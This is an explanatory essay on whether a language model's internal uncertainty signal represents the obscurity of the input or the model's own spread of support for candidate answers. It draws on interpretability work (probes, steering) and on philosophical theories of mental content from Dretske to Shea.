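# What makes a neural activation about another activation rather than about the input

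## The question: when one activation is about another

A neural network turns an input into an output by computing a series of long lists of numbers, called activations. Researchers often describe particular patterns of activations as representations. For example, one pattern in a language model might represent that a text is in French, and another that a film review is hostile. Some researchers make the bolder claim that certain patterns represent something about the network itself, such as how uncertain it is about the answer it is about to give. But many causes of a language model's uncertainty lie in the input. Questions about obscure people tend to leave a model uncertain, so a pattern that rises and falls with the uncertainty will usually rise and fall with the obscurity too. Philosophers, neuroscientists and machine-learning researchers disagree over what determines which of the two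 the pattern is about.

Whether an activation is about another activation or about the input affects what developers can use it for. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) describes an internal representation of confidence that forms just before a model answers, and reports that intervening on it changes how often the model declines to answer. If that representation is about the model's own knowledge, it may guard against errors from many sources, but if it is about rare names, it won't help when the model gets a hard question about a famous person.

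### Activations, directions and steering

The networks discussed here are mostly transformers, the design behind current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers, often several dozen. At each token's position it keeps a vector, a list of up to several thousand numbers, and every layer adds to that vector. The running total is called the residual stream. Components called attention heads carry information between positions, so the vector at the end of a question can reflect the whole question. An activation is the list of numbers the network computes at one layer and one position while processing one input.

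Each activation is a point in a space with as many dimensions as the list has numbers. A direction is a line in that space, and researchers read how far an activation lies along the line as the value of some feature. To find a useful direction they often train a probe, a small classifier that reads a property off activations. Moreno Cencerrado, Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, used about the simplest probe there is. They put trivia questions to open models, recorded the activation h at the last token of each question, before the model had produced any of its answer, and then graded the answer that followed. The average activation over questions with right answers gave one point, μ_true, and the average over questions with wrong answers gave another, μ_false. The direction is the difference between them, w = μ_true − μ_false. With μ for the midpoint of the two averages,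 a new activation gets the score

score(h) = (h − μ)ᵀw / ‖w‖,

which is its position along the line, with zero halfway between the averages. A high score goes with a right answer, so the same score with its sign reversed is an uncertainty signal. The direction that came out of the trivia questions also helped to separate right from wrong answers about the birth years of notable people, though it was of little use on mathematical word problems.

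The network may not use the information that a probe finds in it. Steering tests whether it does. The researcher adds a multiple of a vector d to an activation while the model runs, h ← h + αd, and observes how the model's behavior changes. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) steered a small chat model with directions that respond to known and unknown names. They found these directions with sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that rewrite an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Steered toward "unknown", the model refused to answer almost every question in a set of 100 about people and things it did not know, and it could even be made to refuse a question about a famous basketball player. Steered toward "known", it invented facts about a player who does not exist. These interventions were large, with an added vector about twice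 as long as the activation. When the vector represents a concept that the experimenter asks the model to notice, as in Lindsey's *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), the technique is called concept injection.

### Content and the possibility of error

Philosophers use "content" to mean what a representation is about. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) gives the example of neurons in V1, an early visual area of the brain, whose activity correlates with edges in the visual scene. If the content of such a neuron's firing is that there is an edge at a certain place, the neuron misrepresents the scene when it fires without an edge there or stays silent when there is one. Content therefore determines the conditions under which a state is correct, called its correctness conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*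 makes the same point about beliefs. Changing the content of a belief about today's weather can change the belief from true to false even if the weather stays the same.

Machine-learning researchers mostly use "representation" more loosely than philosophers do. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) says the word usually means an internal encoding that a model can operate on, and that engineers who use it don't have to explain what determines its content. That is harmless for most engineering. Under the least demanding notion identified in *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026), any internal state that carries information about a thing represents that thing, so a person's heart rate represents their excitement. An activation could then represent the obscurity of a name, the model's uncertainty and much else at once. We need the philosophers' stricter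 notion to ask which of these the activation is about.

The stricter notion allows a representation to be about something inside the system. Baker and colleagues start from a definition on which a representation may stand for part of the environment or for another internal state. Peters and Azimi Asrari (2025), in *How brains build higher order representations of uncertainty*, use two terms for the same contrast. A first-order representation is about the world, such as an object or its position. A higher-order representation, or metarepresentation, is about a first-order one, for example about how noisy it is or whether it came from the senses or from imagination. If one state in the visual system represents that a dot is moving left, another might represent that this estimate of the motion is unreliable. A state that represents fog on a window is still first-order, even though the fog makes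 the estimate unreliable.

Whether one activation is about another depends only on its content. Peters and Azimi Asrari warn against confusing higher-order representation with "higher-order cognition" such as switching between tasks, which can be sophisticated and still be entirely about the world. The term "second-order" can cause a similar confusion in research on language models. In *U-Space*, Braun, Loose and colleagues (2026) built directions for doubt and certainty from words a model might use to express them, and showed that steering along these directions makes models hesitate even on simple questions. They call uncertainty in the output probabilities "first-order" and uncertainty that the model can put into words "second-order". A signal could be second-order in that sense and still be only about the question.

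### A question about a named person

Suppose that someone asks a language model in what year a certain person was born. Three quantities matter.

X is the obscurity of the name, which is a property of the input. It is high when little has been written about the person, and one could measure it by counting documents, without examining the model.

H is the model's internal support for the candidate answers. At some layer, one year may have nearly all the support, or a dozen years may have a little each. H is a first-order state, since its subject is when the person was born. Whether the support is concentrated or spread out is a feature of H, much as noise is a feature of an estimate of motion. (In a real model the support need not sit in one tidy place. Ferrando and colleagues traced recall through early attention heads that assemble the name and later ones that fetch facts about its bearer.)

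M is the uncertainty signal, a direction along which activation is high when the model is likely to answer wrongly. It is read at the end of the question, before any answer. Ferrando and colleagues found a direction of this kind in a small chat model. When they compared a question the model went on to get wrong with one it got right, activation along the direction was higher on the wrong one about 73% of the time.

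M has at least four possible contents. In two of them, "my" refers to the model in which M occurs and implies nothing about whether the model has a self.

| Candidate content | What it concerns | A high M is correct when |
|---|---|---|
| The name is obscure | The input | Little has been written about the person |
| The question is hard | The input | Most well-informed answerers would fail |
| My support is spread | The state H | No single year dominates the support |
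| My answer will be wrong | The coming output, and the world | The year that the model gives is not the true one |

The four conditions usually hold or fail together, so one signal can seem to represent all of them, but for some questions only some of the conditions hold. If the training data happened to repeat a minor poet's only biography many times, the name is obscure but the support is concentrated. If a celebrity lied about her age, the name is famous but the support may be split between two years. And if a hundred websites copied one mistaken date, the support may be concentrated on the wrong year. In that last case, a high M would be correct if its content is "my answer will be wrong" and mistaken if its content is "my support is spread".

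Only "my support is spread" is clearly higher-order. "My answer will be wrong" is harder to classify because, although it concerns the model, it is about a sentence that does not yet exist and a fact about the world that would make that sentence false. A state could predict the error from the name alone, without representing H.

The four are not exhaustive either. When Ferrando and colleagues looked for ordinary text that activated their direction most strongly, they found news items in which the cause of a fire was still under investigation or a patient's condition had not been disclosed. In these items, the people who lack the information are investigators and newspaper readers. The direction may mean something as general as "something is unknown", with the model's own ignorance as a special case. But the same direction may also serve different purposes at the end of a question and in the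 middle of a news report.

### Chain, fork and relay

A network can compute M from H without M being about H. A transformer computes every layer from the activations of the layer before, so if being computed from H were enough, almost everything in the network past the first layer would be a higher-order representation. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) give the example of sentiment in *Can LLMs Introspect?*. A model that classifies a review as hostile computes that verdict from its own hidden states, but the verdict is about the review. The paper compares the additional requirement to reflection in programming. An ordinary program uses the values in its memory, while a reflective program can also obtain descriptions of those values and act on them. All transformers use their activations, but this doesn't establish that any of them also represent those activations.

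The wiring still matters, and two simple patterns will recur.

Chain: X → H → M

Fork: H ← X → M

In a chain, the input affects M only through H, so changing the name while holding the support fixed does not change M. In a fork, the input affects H and M separately, so M stays the same if the support changes while the name is held fixed. A network can also combine the two, with one path from the input to M that runs through H and another that bypasses H.

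Which pattern holds depends on the signal and the model, and it can be surprising. In one of the models that Ferrando and colleagues studied, the directions for known and unknown names separate the two best from about layer 9 onwards, while the attention heads that fetch facts about the named person are at layers 18 and 20. Steering toward "unknown" at the name made those heads attend to the name less. In this model, then, recognition of the name influences recall of the facts, and a recognition signal at layer 9 cannot be a readout of what heads at layer 18 fetch, because it is computed earlier. A signal at the end of the question comes later in the computation and could belong to a chain, a fork or a mixture.

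Suppose that it belongs to a chain. M might even then be a relay, a state that another internal state causes but that is about whatever that other state is about. The distinction comes from Sebastián and Artiga, in *Can Informational Theories account for Metarepresentation?*, who separate representations of other representations from those that other representations merely cause. Their example is a red object in motion. One stream of processing in the visual system represents its colour and another its movement, and both feed a later state that binds the two together. The later state depends on the earlier ones at every step, and yet it represents a moving red object, out in the world, and no part of the visual system. On the relay reading of the running example, H drives M, but M concerns what H concerns, the person and the question about that person. Its content would be something like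 "this question is hard". (Singh and colleagues borrow the phrase "causal relay" from the philosopher William Ramsey for a different thing, a state that passes an effect along and may represent nothing, like the metal strip that bends with the temperature.)

A fork does not quite rule out the higher-order reading. A drop in air pressure causes both a falling barometer and a storm, and people treat the barometer as being about the storm even though neither causes the other. So M could be about the question even in a chain, and arguably about H even in a fork.

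### What an answer has to deliver

A theory of content therefore needs a rule that selects one of the candidates based on facts about M, such as what causes it, what training shaped it to do, or which later parts of the network use it. Researchers must be able to establish these facts without already knowing the content. The rule must also allow for M to be wrong.

Error is harder to account for. Landau and Keren describe the classic difficulty, which the philosopher Jerry Fodor named the disjunction problem. Dogs normally cause a certain activation in the brain, but in poor light a horse causes it too. If the content were simply whatever causes the activation, it would be "dog, or horse in poor light", and the response to the horse would not be a mistake. The same problem arises for M. One of the "unknown" directions that Ferrando and colleagues found responds to the misspelt name "Michael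 Joordan". M might respond to it too, even if the model then gives Michael Jordan's birth year correctly from a single well-supported candidate. In that case, M has misfired if its content is "my support is spread", but it may well be right if its content is "the name is obscure", since that string of letters is rare. Someone determined to defend M can also always rewrite its content as "the support is spread or the name is misspelt", so that M is never wrong.

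Information alone does not settle what an internal state represents. Baker and colleagues imagine two people, one of whom wears prism glasses that flip the image reaching the eyes. That person at first reaches to the left for things on the right, and the natural explanation is that the visual system misrepresents where they are. Yet both people's internal states carry the same amount of information about the scene, so an account based only on information cannot explain the error. Such an account also leaves content unsettled in ordinary cases. A neuron that responds to a bright patch beside a dark one carries information about an edge in the image, the boundary of an object and surface texture, so on this account it represents all three.

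Work on introspection in language models has made explicit the requirement that one internal state represent another, but has not met it. Lindsey counts a model's report on itself as introspective only if, among other conditions, it derives from an internal representation of the reported state. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) adopts the same condition. Singh and colleagues require much the same and concede that they have no direct test for it, partly because theorists still disagree about what makes one state a representation of another. The proposed criteria include the information it carries, its function, its structural correspondence to the other state, its use downstream, or some combination of these.

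## Why correlation does not settle what an activation is about

The information a state carries is the easiest to measure of the things that might determine what it represents. A researcher could record M, the uncertainty signal, on ten thousand questions, measure the obscurity of each name and the spread of the model's support, and calculate which of the two M correlates with more strongly. Philosophers call this kind of statistical dependence covariation, and several have based theories of content on it. If such a theory were right, we could determine what M represents from enough measurements.

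### Information as certainty

The philosopher Fred Dretske proposed the best-known early theory. A signal r carries the information that s is F, according to Dretske (1983), in *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, if and only if

P(s is F | r, k) = 1, although P(s is F | k) < 1,

where k is what the receiver already knows. A gas gauge carries the information that there is fuel in the tank only if the reading makes it certain that there is.

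Dretske required certainty partly so that information could survive copying. Suppose a signal only had to make something 90% likely to carry information about it. Then C could make B 91% likely, and B could make A 91% likely, while C made A only 83% likely. C would carry information about B, and B about A, but C would carry none about A. When every link is certain, information passes along the whole chain, which Dretske called the xerox principle. For example, if a sound carries the information that the doorbell is ringing, and the ringing carries the information that someone is pressing the button, then the sound carries the information that someone is pressing the button.

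The same principle makes Dretske's information a poor guide to the content of M. If a high M guaranteed that the support was spread, and spread support guaranteed that the name was obscure, M would carry both pieces of information, and the definition does not determine which one is the content. M could also never be mistaken, because by definition it can carry the information that s is F only if s is F. Dretske distinguished content from information. He held that the content of a belief is the kind of information that a structure in the brain developed, through learning, to carry, which requires more than correlation.

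Dretske's definition also requires a probability of 1, and signals rarely provide that certainty. In *Probability and information*, a commentary on Dretske's book, Suppes called this requirement a mistake. Under the definition, the uncertainty direction that Ferrando and colleagues found carries no information about errors, even though it is a useful but imperfect correlate of wrong answers.

### The best correlate

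Later theorists compared probabilities instead of requiring certainty. Marius Usher's *A Statistical Referential Theory of Content* (2001) proposes that a concept represents the class of objects most likely to have caused it. A fox at dusk may trigger someone's dog concept, but the concept still means dog because dogs trigger it more reliably than foxes do. The theory can therefore count the response to the fox as an error. In *Comment on Ryder's SINBAD Neurosemantics*, Usher argued that statistical relations are enough to explain misrepresentation without appealing to biological functions.

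Usher's measure is mutual information. For a particular state R and a particular thing S it is

MI(R; S) = log₂ [ P(R and S) / (P(R) P(S)) ],

which is zero when R and S are independent and positive when each makes the other more likely. The ratio in the brackets equals P(R | S)/P(R), and it also equals P(S | R)/P(S), so one can compare amounts of information by comparing conditional probabilities. In the version that Sebastián and Artiga discuss, R represents S when two conditions hold:

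- Best cause: P(R | S) > P(R | S′) for every rival thing S′.
- Best sign: P(S | R) > P(S | R′) for every rival state R′.

Artiga and Sebastián, in *Informational Theories of Content and Mental Representation*, explain why one might require both that the thing represented be the best cause of the neural activity and that the activity be the best sign of that thing. A group of neurons might respond to all mammals, in a person who mostly meets dogs. Dogs may be the best cause of its activity, but the group does not represent dogs if the person also has neurons for dogs in particular, since activity in those neurons is a better sign that a dog is present.

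The combined rule is not quite Usher's own, because Usher offered the two conditions separately, as accounts of two kinds of content. The philosopher Rosa Cao pointed this out when Sebastián and Artiga first presented their case at an online conference in 2015. This makes little difference here, because the objections apply to each condition taken alone.

### The uncertainty signal in numbers

Whether M is about the name or the support depends on the wiring. Suppose half the names in a set of questions are rare, and the model's support is spread for 80% of the rare names and 10% of the common ones. To keep the arithmetic simple, let M be either high or low.

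In the chain, X → H → M, the signal responds only to the support. Say that M is high 90% of the time when the support is spread and 5% of the time when it is peaked. Then

P(M high | rare) = 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.73.

In the fork, H ← X → M, the signal responds only to the name. Say that M is high 90% of the time for rare names and 5% of the time for common ones. Of the questions with spread support, 0.40/0.45 or about 89% have rare names, so

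P(M high | spread) ≈ 0.89 × 0.9 + 0.11 × 0.05 ≈ 0.81.

| | Chain | Fork |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a high M, given a rare name | 0.73 | 0.90 |
| Chance of a high M, given spread support | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| Average information in M about the name | 0.28 bits | 0.62 bits |
| Average information in M about the support | 0.62 bits | 0.28 bits |

A bit is the information in one toss of a fair coin. In the chain, the best cause of a high M is spread support, and in the fork it is a rare name.

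The result for the chain is an instance of a theorem called the data processing inequality. Write I(M;H) for the mutual information between M and H, averaged over all their values, and I(M;X|H) for what X adds about M once one knows H. Someone who learns both H and X ends up knowing the same amount about M whichever comes first, so

I(M;H) + I(M;X|H) = I(M;X) + I(M;H|X).

In a chain X → H → M, I(M;X|H) is zero because X affects M only through H. Since I(M;H|X) cannot be negative, I(M;H) ≥ I(M;X), so M always carries at least as much information about H as about X.

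In a transformer, each layer depends on the text only through the layer before it, so the text, the whole preceding layer and the activation M form a chain no matter what M responds to. The preceding layer therefore carries at least as much information about M as the text does. The text carries just as much, because nothing random happens in the network before it picks a word, so the full text determines M exactly, as the full preceding layer does. If carrying the most information were enough for content, every activation past the first layer would have an equal claim to be about the network and about the text. Statistics can favor one over the other only after somebody chooses coarser quantities to compare, such as "rare" and "spread", and they don't determine which quantities to choose. Cao raises a general worry of this kind, that theories of content often take for granted a list of candidates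 that happens to look natural to us.

Correlations can still help establish the wiring. Among rare names, M is high in the chain for 90% of those with spread support and 5% of those with peaked support, while in the fork it is high for 90% of both. Intervening on H gives better evidence, particularly when a researcher can measure H only roughly. But someone who knows the wiring may still not know the content. In the chain, a high M could be a relay that means "this question is hard", even though its best correlate is spread support. In the fork, M could be about the support as a barometer is about the coming storm, even though its best correlate is the name.

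### A moving red object

The relay possibility could be dismissed if a state that correlates most closely with H counted as being about H. Sebastián and Artiga show the problem with that assumption using the example of a moving red object, where hardly anyone doubts what the states are about. RED is the visual state for the object's colour, MOVING is the one for its motion, and RED-MOVING is the later state that binds the two.

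1. RED-MOVING represents a moving red object, out in the world.
2. The object produces RED-MOVING by way of RED and MOVING, so the object, the pair of earlier states and RED-MOVING form a chain.
3. In a chain, the last member is at least as likely given the middle one as given the first. The pair is therefore at least as good a cause of RED-MOVING as the object is.
4. In at least some creatures, no other state is a better sign of the pair than RED-MOVING.
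5. So by the best-correlate rule RED-MOVING has at least as good a claim to represent two states of the visual system as to represent the object. It would be a metarepresentation, contrary to premise 1.

The argument depends most on premise 3. Sebastián and Artiga derive it from the data processing inequality, but a more direct proof exists. The probability of RED-MOVING given the object is a weighted average of its probability when the pair is active and its probability when the pair is not, and a weighted average cannot exceed the larger of its two values. RED-MOVING is usually strictly more probable given the pair than given the object, because the visual system sometimes fails to register, say, the motion of a moving red object. MOVING then stays inactive, and RED-MOVING usually does too. Such misses lower the probability of RED-MOVING given the object, but not given the pair.

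Sebastián and Artiga's 2015 version of the argument compared the moving red object with MOVING alone. Ryder replied that most moving things are not red. If one moving thing in ten is red, MOVING leads to RED-MOVING only about a tenth of the time, so RED-MOVING correlates much better with the object than with MOVING. Ryder suggested comparing the object with RED and MOVING together instead. Sebastián and Artiga admitted the mistake, and their later version, published in *Topoi* in 2020, uses the pair. The two states also seem to need to concern the same place, because a parked red car beside a moving green one would activate both RED and MOVING without any moving red object present. This is easy to grant, since early visual areas keep track of place.

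Premise 4 is weaker, but the argument depends little on it. If RED, MOVING and RED-MOVING were a creature's only representations, no other representation could be a better sign of RED and MOVING than RED-MOVING. A richer visual system might contain a better sign of the pair. The rule would then no longer imply that RED-MOVING is about RED and MOVING, but it still would not imply that RED-MOVING is about the object, because the object would still not be its best cause.

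Cao doubted that vision works as the argument assumes. A ball looks the same red in sunshine as in lamplight, although very different light reaches the eye. Many different early states must therefore lead to the same later state, which would then correlate more strongly with the ball than with any one early state. Sebastián and Artiga answer that one can group the early states, and that RED-MOVING then correlates at least as strongly with "MOVING, together with red-in-sunshine or red-in-lamplight or red-in-shade" as with the ball.

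The answer works, and they may have conceded more than they needed to. When the lamplight state occurs with MOVING, RED-MOVING normally follows, and the averaging argument shows that at least one early state must predict RED-MOVING as well as the ball does. Varied lighting instead lowers the probability that the lamplight state is present given RED-MOVING. Cao's observation therefore counts against a single early state as the best overall correlate, but it does not restore the ball as the best cause.

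A defender of the rule might object that an either-or list of brain states is too contrived for anyone to represent. But for M, a ban on contrived categories strict enough to exclude the list of early visual states might well exclude "my support is spread" too, since countless patterns of activation count as spread support. Ryder finds restrictions on content arbitrary, because people represent categories that nature does not mark out, such as furniture. Without restrictions, however, a visual state for squares will tend to correlate more closely with squares in good light than with squares in general.

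### A metarepresentation that comes out as being about red things

Sebastián and Artiga argue that the best correlate can also be too far from the state, so looking one step further out would not always correct the error. They take a state, SEEING-RED, whose content is by assumption that RED is occurring, such as the belief that one is seeing something red. They argue that under the best-correlate rule, this state can turn out to represent red things instead.

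They start with the best-sign condition. It may take more to produce the belief than to produce RED itself. On one model, activity in RED gives rise to the higher-order state only if it is strong enough to be reliable. Suppose that red things cause half of the weak activity in RED and nine tenths of the strong activity. Then a red thing is more likely to be present given SEEING-RED than given RED, and SEEING-RED may be the best sign of red things that the person has. (Sebastián and Artiga's own figures concern how often red things trigger RED, which is not quite the probability that the comparison requires, but the point survives.)

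It is harder to make the best-cause condition favor red things over RED, as they acknowledge. In a chain from red things through RED to SEEING-RED, the data processing inequality guarantees that RED predicts SEEING-RED at least as well as red things do. So they add another stimulus that is common around red things and triggers SEEING-RED without going through RED. SEEING-RED can then occur even when RED fails to respond to a red thing. If this happens often enough, red things predict SEEING-RED better than RED does.

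The same can be true of the uncertainty signal. Suppose that M receives two inputs, one that depends on the support and one that depends directly on the name, perhaps through unusual spelling. M is high with probability 0.9 when the name is rare and the support is spread, 0.5 when only one of these holds, and 0.05 when neither does. With the mix of questions used above, half of them about rare names, P(M high | spread) is 0.86 and P(M high | rare) is 0.82, so by the rule, spread support is M's best cause. Now suppose the network stays the same but only a fifth of the questions are about rare names. P(M high | rare) is still 0.82, but P(M high | spread) drops to 0.77, because more of the questions with spread support are now about common names. M's best cause has changed from the model's own state to the input, although only the mix of questions is different.

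(This cannot happen in a pure chain or a pure fork. In the chain P(M high | rare) is always an average of 0.9 and 0.05, so it never overtakes P(M high | spread), and in the fork the same holds the other way round.)

Cao called this half of the argument question-begging, because if an external thing is the best predictor of SEEING-RED, there seems to be no reason to keep calling it a metarepresentation. The objection has some force, since Sebastián and Artiga do simply stipulate its content. But the 2015 paper that Cao was discussing already contains an argument against accepting that SEEING-RED represents red things. The correlation between red things and the extra stimulus is an accident of the surroundings, and nobody loses the ability to believe "I am seeing something red" by moving to a place where the two tend to occur together. That seems right about beliefs but less obviously right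 about M, since no one has an independent way to tell what M means. Still, a developer who wants to know whether a signal concerns the model's knowledge is unlikely to accept an answer that changes with the test set while the model stays the same.

Artiga and Sebastián raise a related objection using droneflies, harmless insects that look like honeybees. A predator has a brain state that makes it avoid bees. The state seems to represent bees, or something dangerous, because otherwise it would be hard to explain why the predator passes up harmless droneflies. Yet if droneflies come to trigger the state more reliably than bees do, the rule implies that it represents droneflies. Artiga and Sebastián add that killing some bees should not change what an animal represents. This point is weaker against the best-cause condition than it sounds, because killing bees does not alter the chance that a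 surviving bee triggers the state. Base rates start to matter for that condition when the candidates overlap, and obscure names and spread support overlap a great deal.

### Ruling internal states out, or letting everything in

One could also exclude internal states from the things a neural state can refer to. *Neurosemantics and categories* (Eliasmith, 2005) holds that a neural state refers to the set of causes on which it has the highest statistical dependence. Eliasmith saw that this leads to "a kind of solipsism", because the cause with the highest dependence will probably be another neural state. He therefore required that the referent not "fall under the computational description", meaning that it cannot be one of the components whose workings the theory of neural computation describes. He reasoned that a theory of representation is about the relation between a system and what the system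 represents, so the rule should apply only to things outside the system.

Sebastián and Artiga find the clause ad hoc and suspect that it is circular. Some philosophers hold that a computation can be identified only by what its states represent. If so, one would have to know what the states represent before applying the clause, which is supposed to determine that. This view of computation is controversial, but their remaining objection does not depend on it. They object that the clause rules out metarepresentation altogether. On higher-order theories of consciousness, a mental state is conscious only if the person represents being in it. Those theories may be false, but a definition of representation should not refute them. The clause would also rule out by definition that M is about the model's support for candidate answers, because that support falls under the computational description.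 No experiment would then bear on the question.

The philosopher Brian Skyrms goes to the other extreme and lets a signal have many contents at once. On his account the content is a whole list of numbers, one for each state that the signal might bear on, and each number records how far the signal moves the probability of that state:

⟨ log₂ [P(S₁ | R)/P(S₁)], log₂ [P(S₂ | R)/P(S₂)], … ⟩

Figdor's *Shannon + Friston = Content* gives an example with two equally likely states and a signal that changes the probability of one to 0.9 and the other to 0.1. The signal's content is ⟨0.85, −2.32⟩. In the chain above, a high M raises the probability of a rare name from 0.5 to 0.844 and the probability of spread support from 0.45 to 0.936, so its content includes 0.76 for the name and 1.06 for the support.

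Cao thinks this solves the problem, because a signal can have both an external and an internal target, and it is a metarepresentation if one of its targets is itself a representation. Sebastián and Artiga reply with a dilemma. If the list of a signal's targets leaves out internal states, there are no metarepresentations. If it includes them, the list for RED-MOVING contains RED and MOVING, and an ordinary visual state looks just like a state about vision. They consider this unacceptable because the two kinds of state explain different abilities. An animal that can see a moving red object may be unable to monitor its own eyesight.

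Skyrms's list is a good summary of what an observer can learn from M, but it does not determine when M is mistaken. Suppose that M is high for the minor poet with the much-repeated biography, whose name is rare although the support is peaked. The signal has raised the probability that the name is rare, which is true, and that the support is not peaked, which is false. The list gives no reason to count the response as a success or as an error. Figdor reports an objection by the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith that a receiver wants to know how the world probably is now, not how far the probabilities have moved. His amendment lists the new probabilities instead of the changes, but it still does not determine whether M is mistaken about the poet.

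### Fodor's asymmetric dependence

Jerry Fodor tried to explain what a concept means without relying on frequencies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* dates the first version of his theory to 1987 and a refined one to 1990. In his theory, errors depend on correct uses, but correct uses don't depend on errors. For example, foxes can trigger the dog concept only because dogs do. The concept means dog because foxes would stop triggering it if dogs did, but dogs would still trigger it if foxes stopped.

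The test's result for M has the advantage of not depending on the mix of questions. Rare names raise M only because spread support does. If spread support no longer raised M, rare names would have no effect on it. If the model learned everyone's biography, so that rare names no longer left its support spread, spread support would still raise M in the few cases where it occurred. The test therefore implies that M is about the support. But it also implies that RED-MOVING is about RED and MOVING, since the moving red object triggers it only because they do. The dependence runs the same way in both chains, so the test doesn't give us the reason we wanted for treating them differently. Sebastián and Artiga suggest looking for that reason in what each state has the function of indicating.

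## Fixing content by function and use

We need an account of functions to say what a state has the function of indicating. A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise, but only the pumping is its function, because hearts spread through evolution by pumping blood. Teleological theories, or teleosemantics, explain content through such functions. They leave room for error because a thing can fail to perform its function. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, a diseased pineal gland still has the function of secreting melatonin even if it can't secrete any. Ruth Millikan's *In Defense of Proper Functions* traces some of these failures to abnormal conditions, under which a device can develop without the structure it needs to perform its function.

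### Senders, signals and consumers

Vervet monkeys in Kenya run into the trees when they hear one alarm call, look up when they hear another and look down when they hear a third. In *Teleosemantics*, David Papineau argues that these responses determine what the calls represent. A call is true in the circumstances in which the response to it would suit the monkeys' survival, so the call that sends them into the trees is about leopards. Pain and Mann (2024), in *Teleosemantics, Structural Resemblance and Predictive Processing*, describe the general pattern:

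1. A receiver, or consumer, has the function of bringing about some effect, such as escape.
2. Whether an act brings about the effect depends on some state of the world that the consumer cannot observe directly.
3. A sender, whose function is to help, produces a signal, and the consumer varies its act with the signal.
4. The consumer does better than it would by ignoring the signal, and the full explanation of this has to mention a relation between the signal and that state of the world. The state of the world is the signal's content.

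Functions can come from learning as well as from evolution. A rat presses a lever because its earlier presses brought food, and Pain and Mann treat those earlier presses as the ancestors of the current one.

In Millikan's version, a signal's content is the condition that had to hold on the past occasions when using the signal helped its consumer survive or spread. The signal could be unreliable, as long as it was right often enough to be worth using. This avoids one of the problems with the best-correlate rule, because changing the mix of test questions does not change the history that gave the signal its function.

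But if content depends on history, measuring activations may not be enough to find it. Donald Davidson imagined Swampman, an exact physical copy of himself that forms by chance. Teleological theories imply that Swampman's brain states have no content when he appears, because no process selected them for anything. Many people find this hard to accept. If these theories are right, two networks with identical weights could differ in content because one was trained and the other formed by chance.

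### The frog and the fly

A frog catches flies by snapping at small, dark things that move past it. The state in its visual system that triggers the snap could represent a fly, food, or just a small, dark, moving thing. If the frog snaps at a lead pellet, it has made a mistake on the first two readings but not on the last.

Fodor argued that functions cannot settle which reading is right. If flies and small, dark, moving things always went together where frogs evolved, then snapping at one was exactly as useful as snapping at the other. The usual reply is that selection depends on causes, which is why the heart's function is to pump blood and not to make a thumping sound. This is correct, but it does not decide the frog's case, because both properties helped to cause the selection. The frog found its food by responding to small, dark, moving things, and it survived because they were nutritious.

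A similar problem is whether a state represents a near cause or a distant one. Light from the fly forms an image on the frog's retina before the visual state occurs, and evolution could not favor responses to flies without also favoring responses to those images. Dretske gave the example of seabed bacteria with tiny internal magnets that guide them down into mud with little oxygen. A bar magnet held nearby can lead them up to their deaths. This is an error if the magnets' function is to indicate low oxygen, but not if it is to indicate the local magnetic field. Dretske proposed that a creature's states have determinate contents only if it can keep learning new ways to detect the distant thing, because then no fixed list of nearer causes would cover every case. But Barry Loewer pointed out that learning stops at death, which makes the list complete.

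The uncertainty signal M raises the same problem. In the chain X → H → M, the near cause of M is H, the model's support for the candidate answers, and the distant cause is X, the obscurity of the name.

Millikan's theory implies that the frog's state represents food, because its prey-catching machinery helped frogs survive only when there was food where they snapped. Retinal images don't feed a frog, so the theory seems to exclude them from the content. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy questions whether it excludes them entirely, since a frog cannot normally catch a fly unless the fly casts a suitable image. Critics also object that the theory makes contents too specific. Infected flies did ancestral frogs no good, so the content might have to be "food that is not infected".

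Karen Neander's theory bases a state's content on what the mechanism that produces it was selected to respond to. A frog's visual system is sensitive to size, darkness and motion but not to nutritional value, so evolution cannot have selected it for responding to nutritional value. The state it produces therefore represents something small, dark and moving. The state can still misrepresent, as when a frog with brain damage tries to catch its own limbs. Neander adds a means-end condition to rule out the retinal image as the content. The visual system responds to images as a means of responding to objects, so the state represents the object.

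This condition supplies the reason that Fodor's dependence test could not supply. RED-MOVING is about the moving red object because the visual system responds to RED and MOVING as a means of responding to that object. Neander proposed the condition for perception, but it can be extended to M. If training favored responding to spread support only as a means of responding to hard questions, M is a relay and is about the question. If training favored responding to spread support for its own sake, M is about the support.

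### Explaining success at a task

Shea's *Representation in Cognitive Science* bases the content of a system's internal states on what explains the system's success. A system has a task function when it reliably produces an outcome in varied circumstances, and when evolution, learning or the outcome's contribution to the system's persistence has stabilized that behavior. Its internal states correlate with many conditions, but their contents are only the conditions that appear in an "unmediated" causal explanation of its success.

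One of Shea's examples is a rat that sees food from a location L in a maze and takes an efficient route to it. A cell in the rat's brain fires when the rat is at L. Its firing might also correlate with a little black dot on the floor and with a certain arrangement of visible features. The route led to the food because it started at L. The dot helps explain this only if we add that it makes the rat likely to be at L. The cell therefore represents being at L.

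By the same reasoning, the frog's state represents a fly, because an object's blackness does not cause a frog to survive. Shea concedes that the content may be indeterminate between "fly" and "flying nutritious object". In a real animal, such an early signal usually has several uses, which would favor a content more like "little black thing". Frances Egan objects that the choice of unmediated explanations reflects the explainer's interests. Shea answers that there is a fact about which conditions cause success, just as it is a fact that an object's mass tips the scales and its volume doesn't, even when the two are correlated.

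States that are only steps in a computation get their contents less directly. In another of Shea's cases, some states correlate with the colour of surfaces and others with local motion, and a later state computed from them correlates with the direction a whole object is moving. The object's direction explains why an animal learned to reach in a certain way. Colour and local motion are not part of that explanation, but they explain why the later state correlates with the object's direction. As with RED-MOVING, all of these states are about the scene.

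### Tracking the stimulus or the internal state

M's function could be described as tracking obscure names or as tracking spread support. Looking at the consumer does not by itself settle which description is right. We could likewise describe the frog's motor system as directing the tongue toward food or toward small, dark, moving things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns that a mere appeal to consumers "would seem to shift the problem without solving it". We also need to ask why the consumer succeeded.

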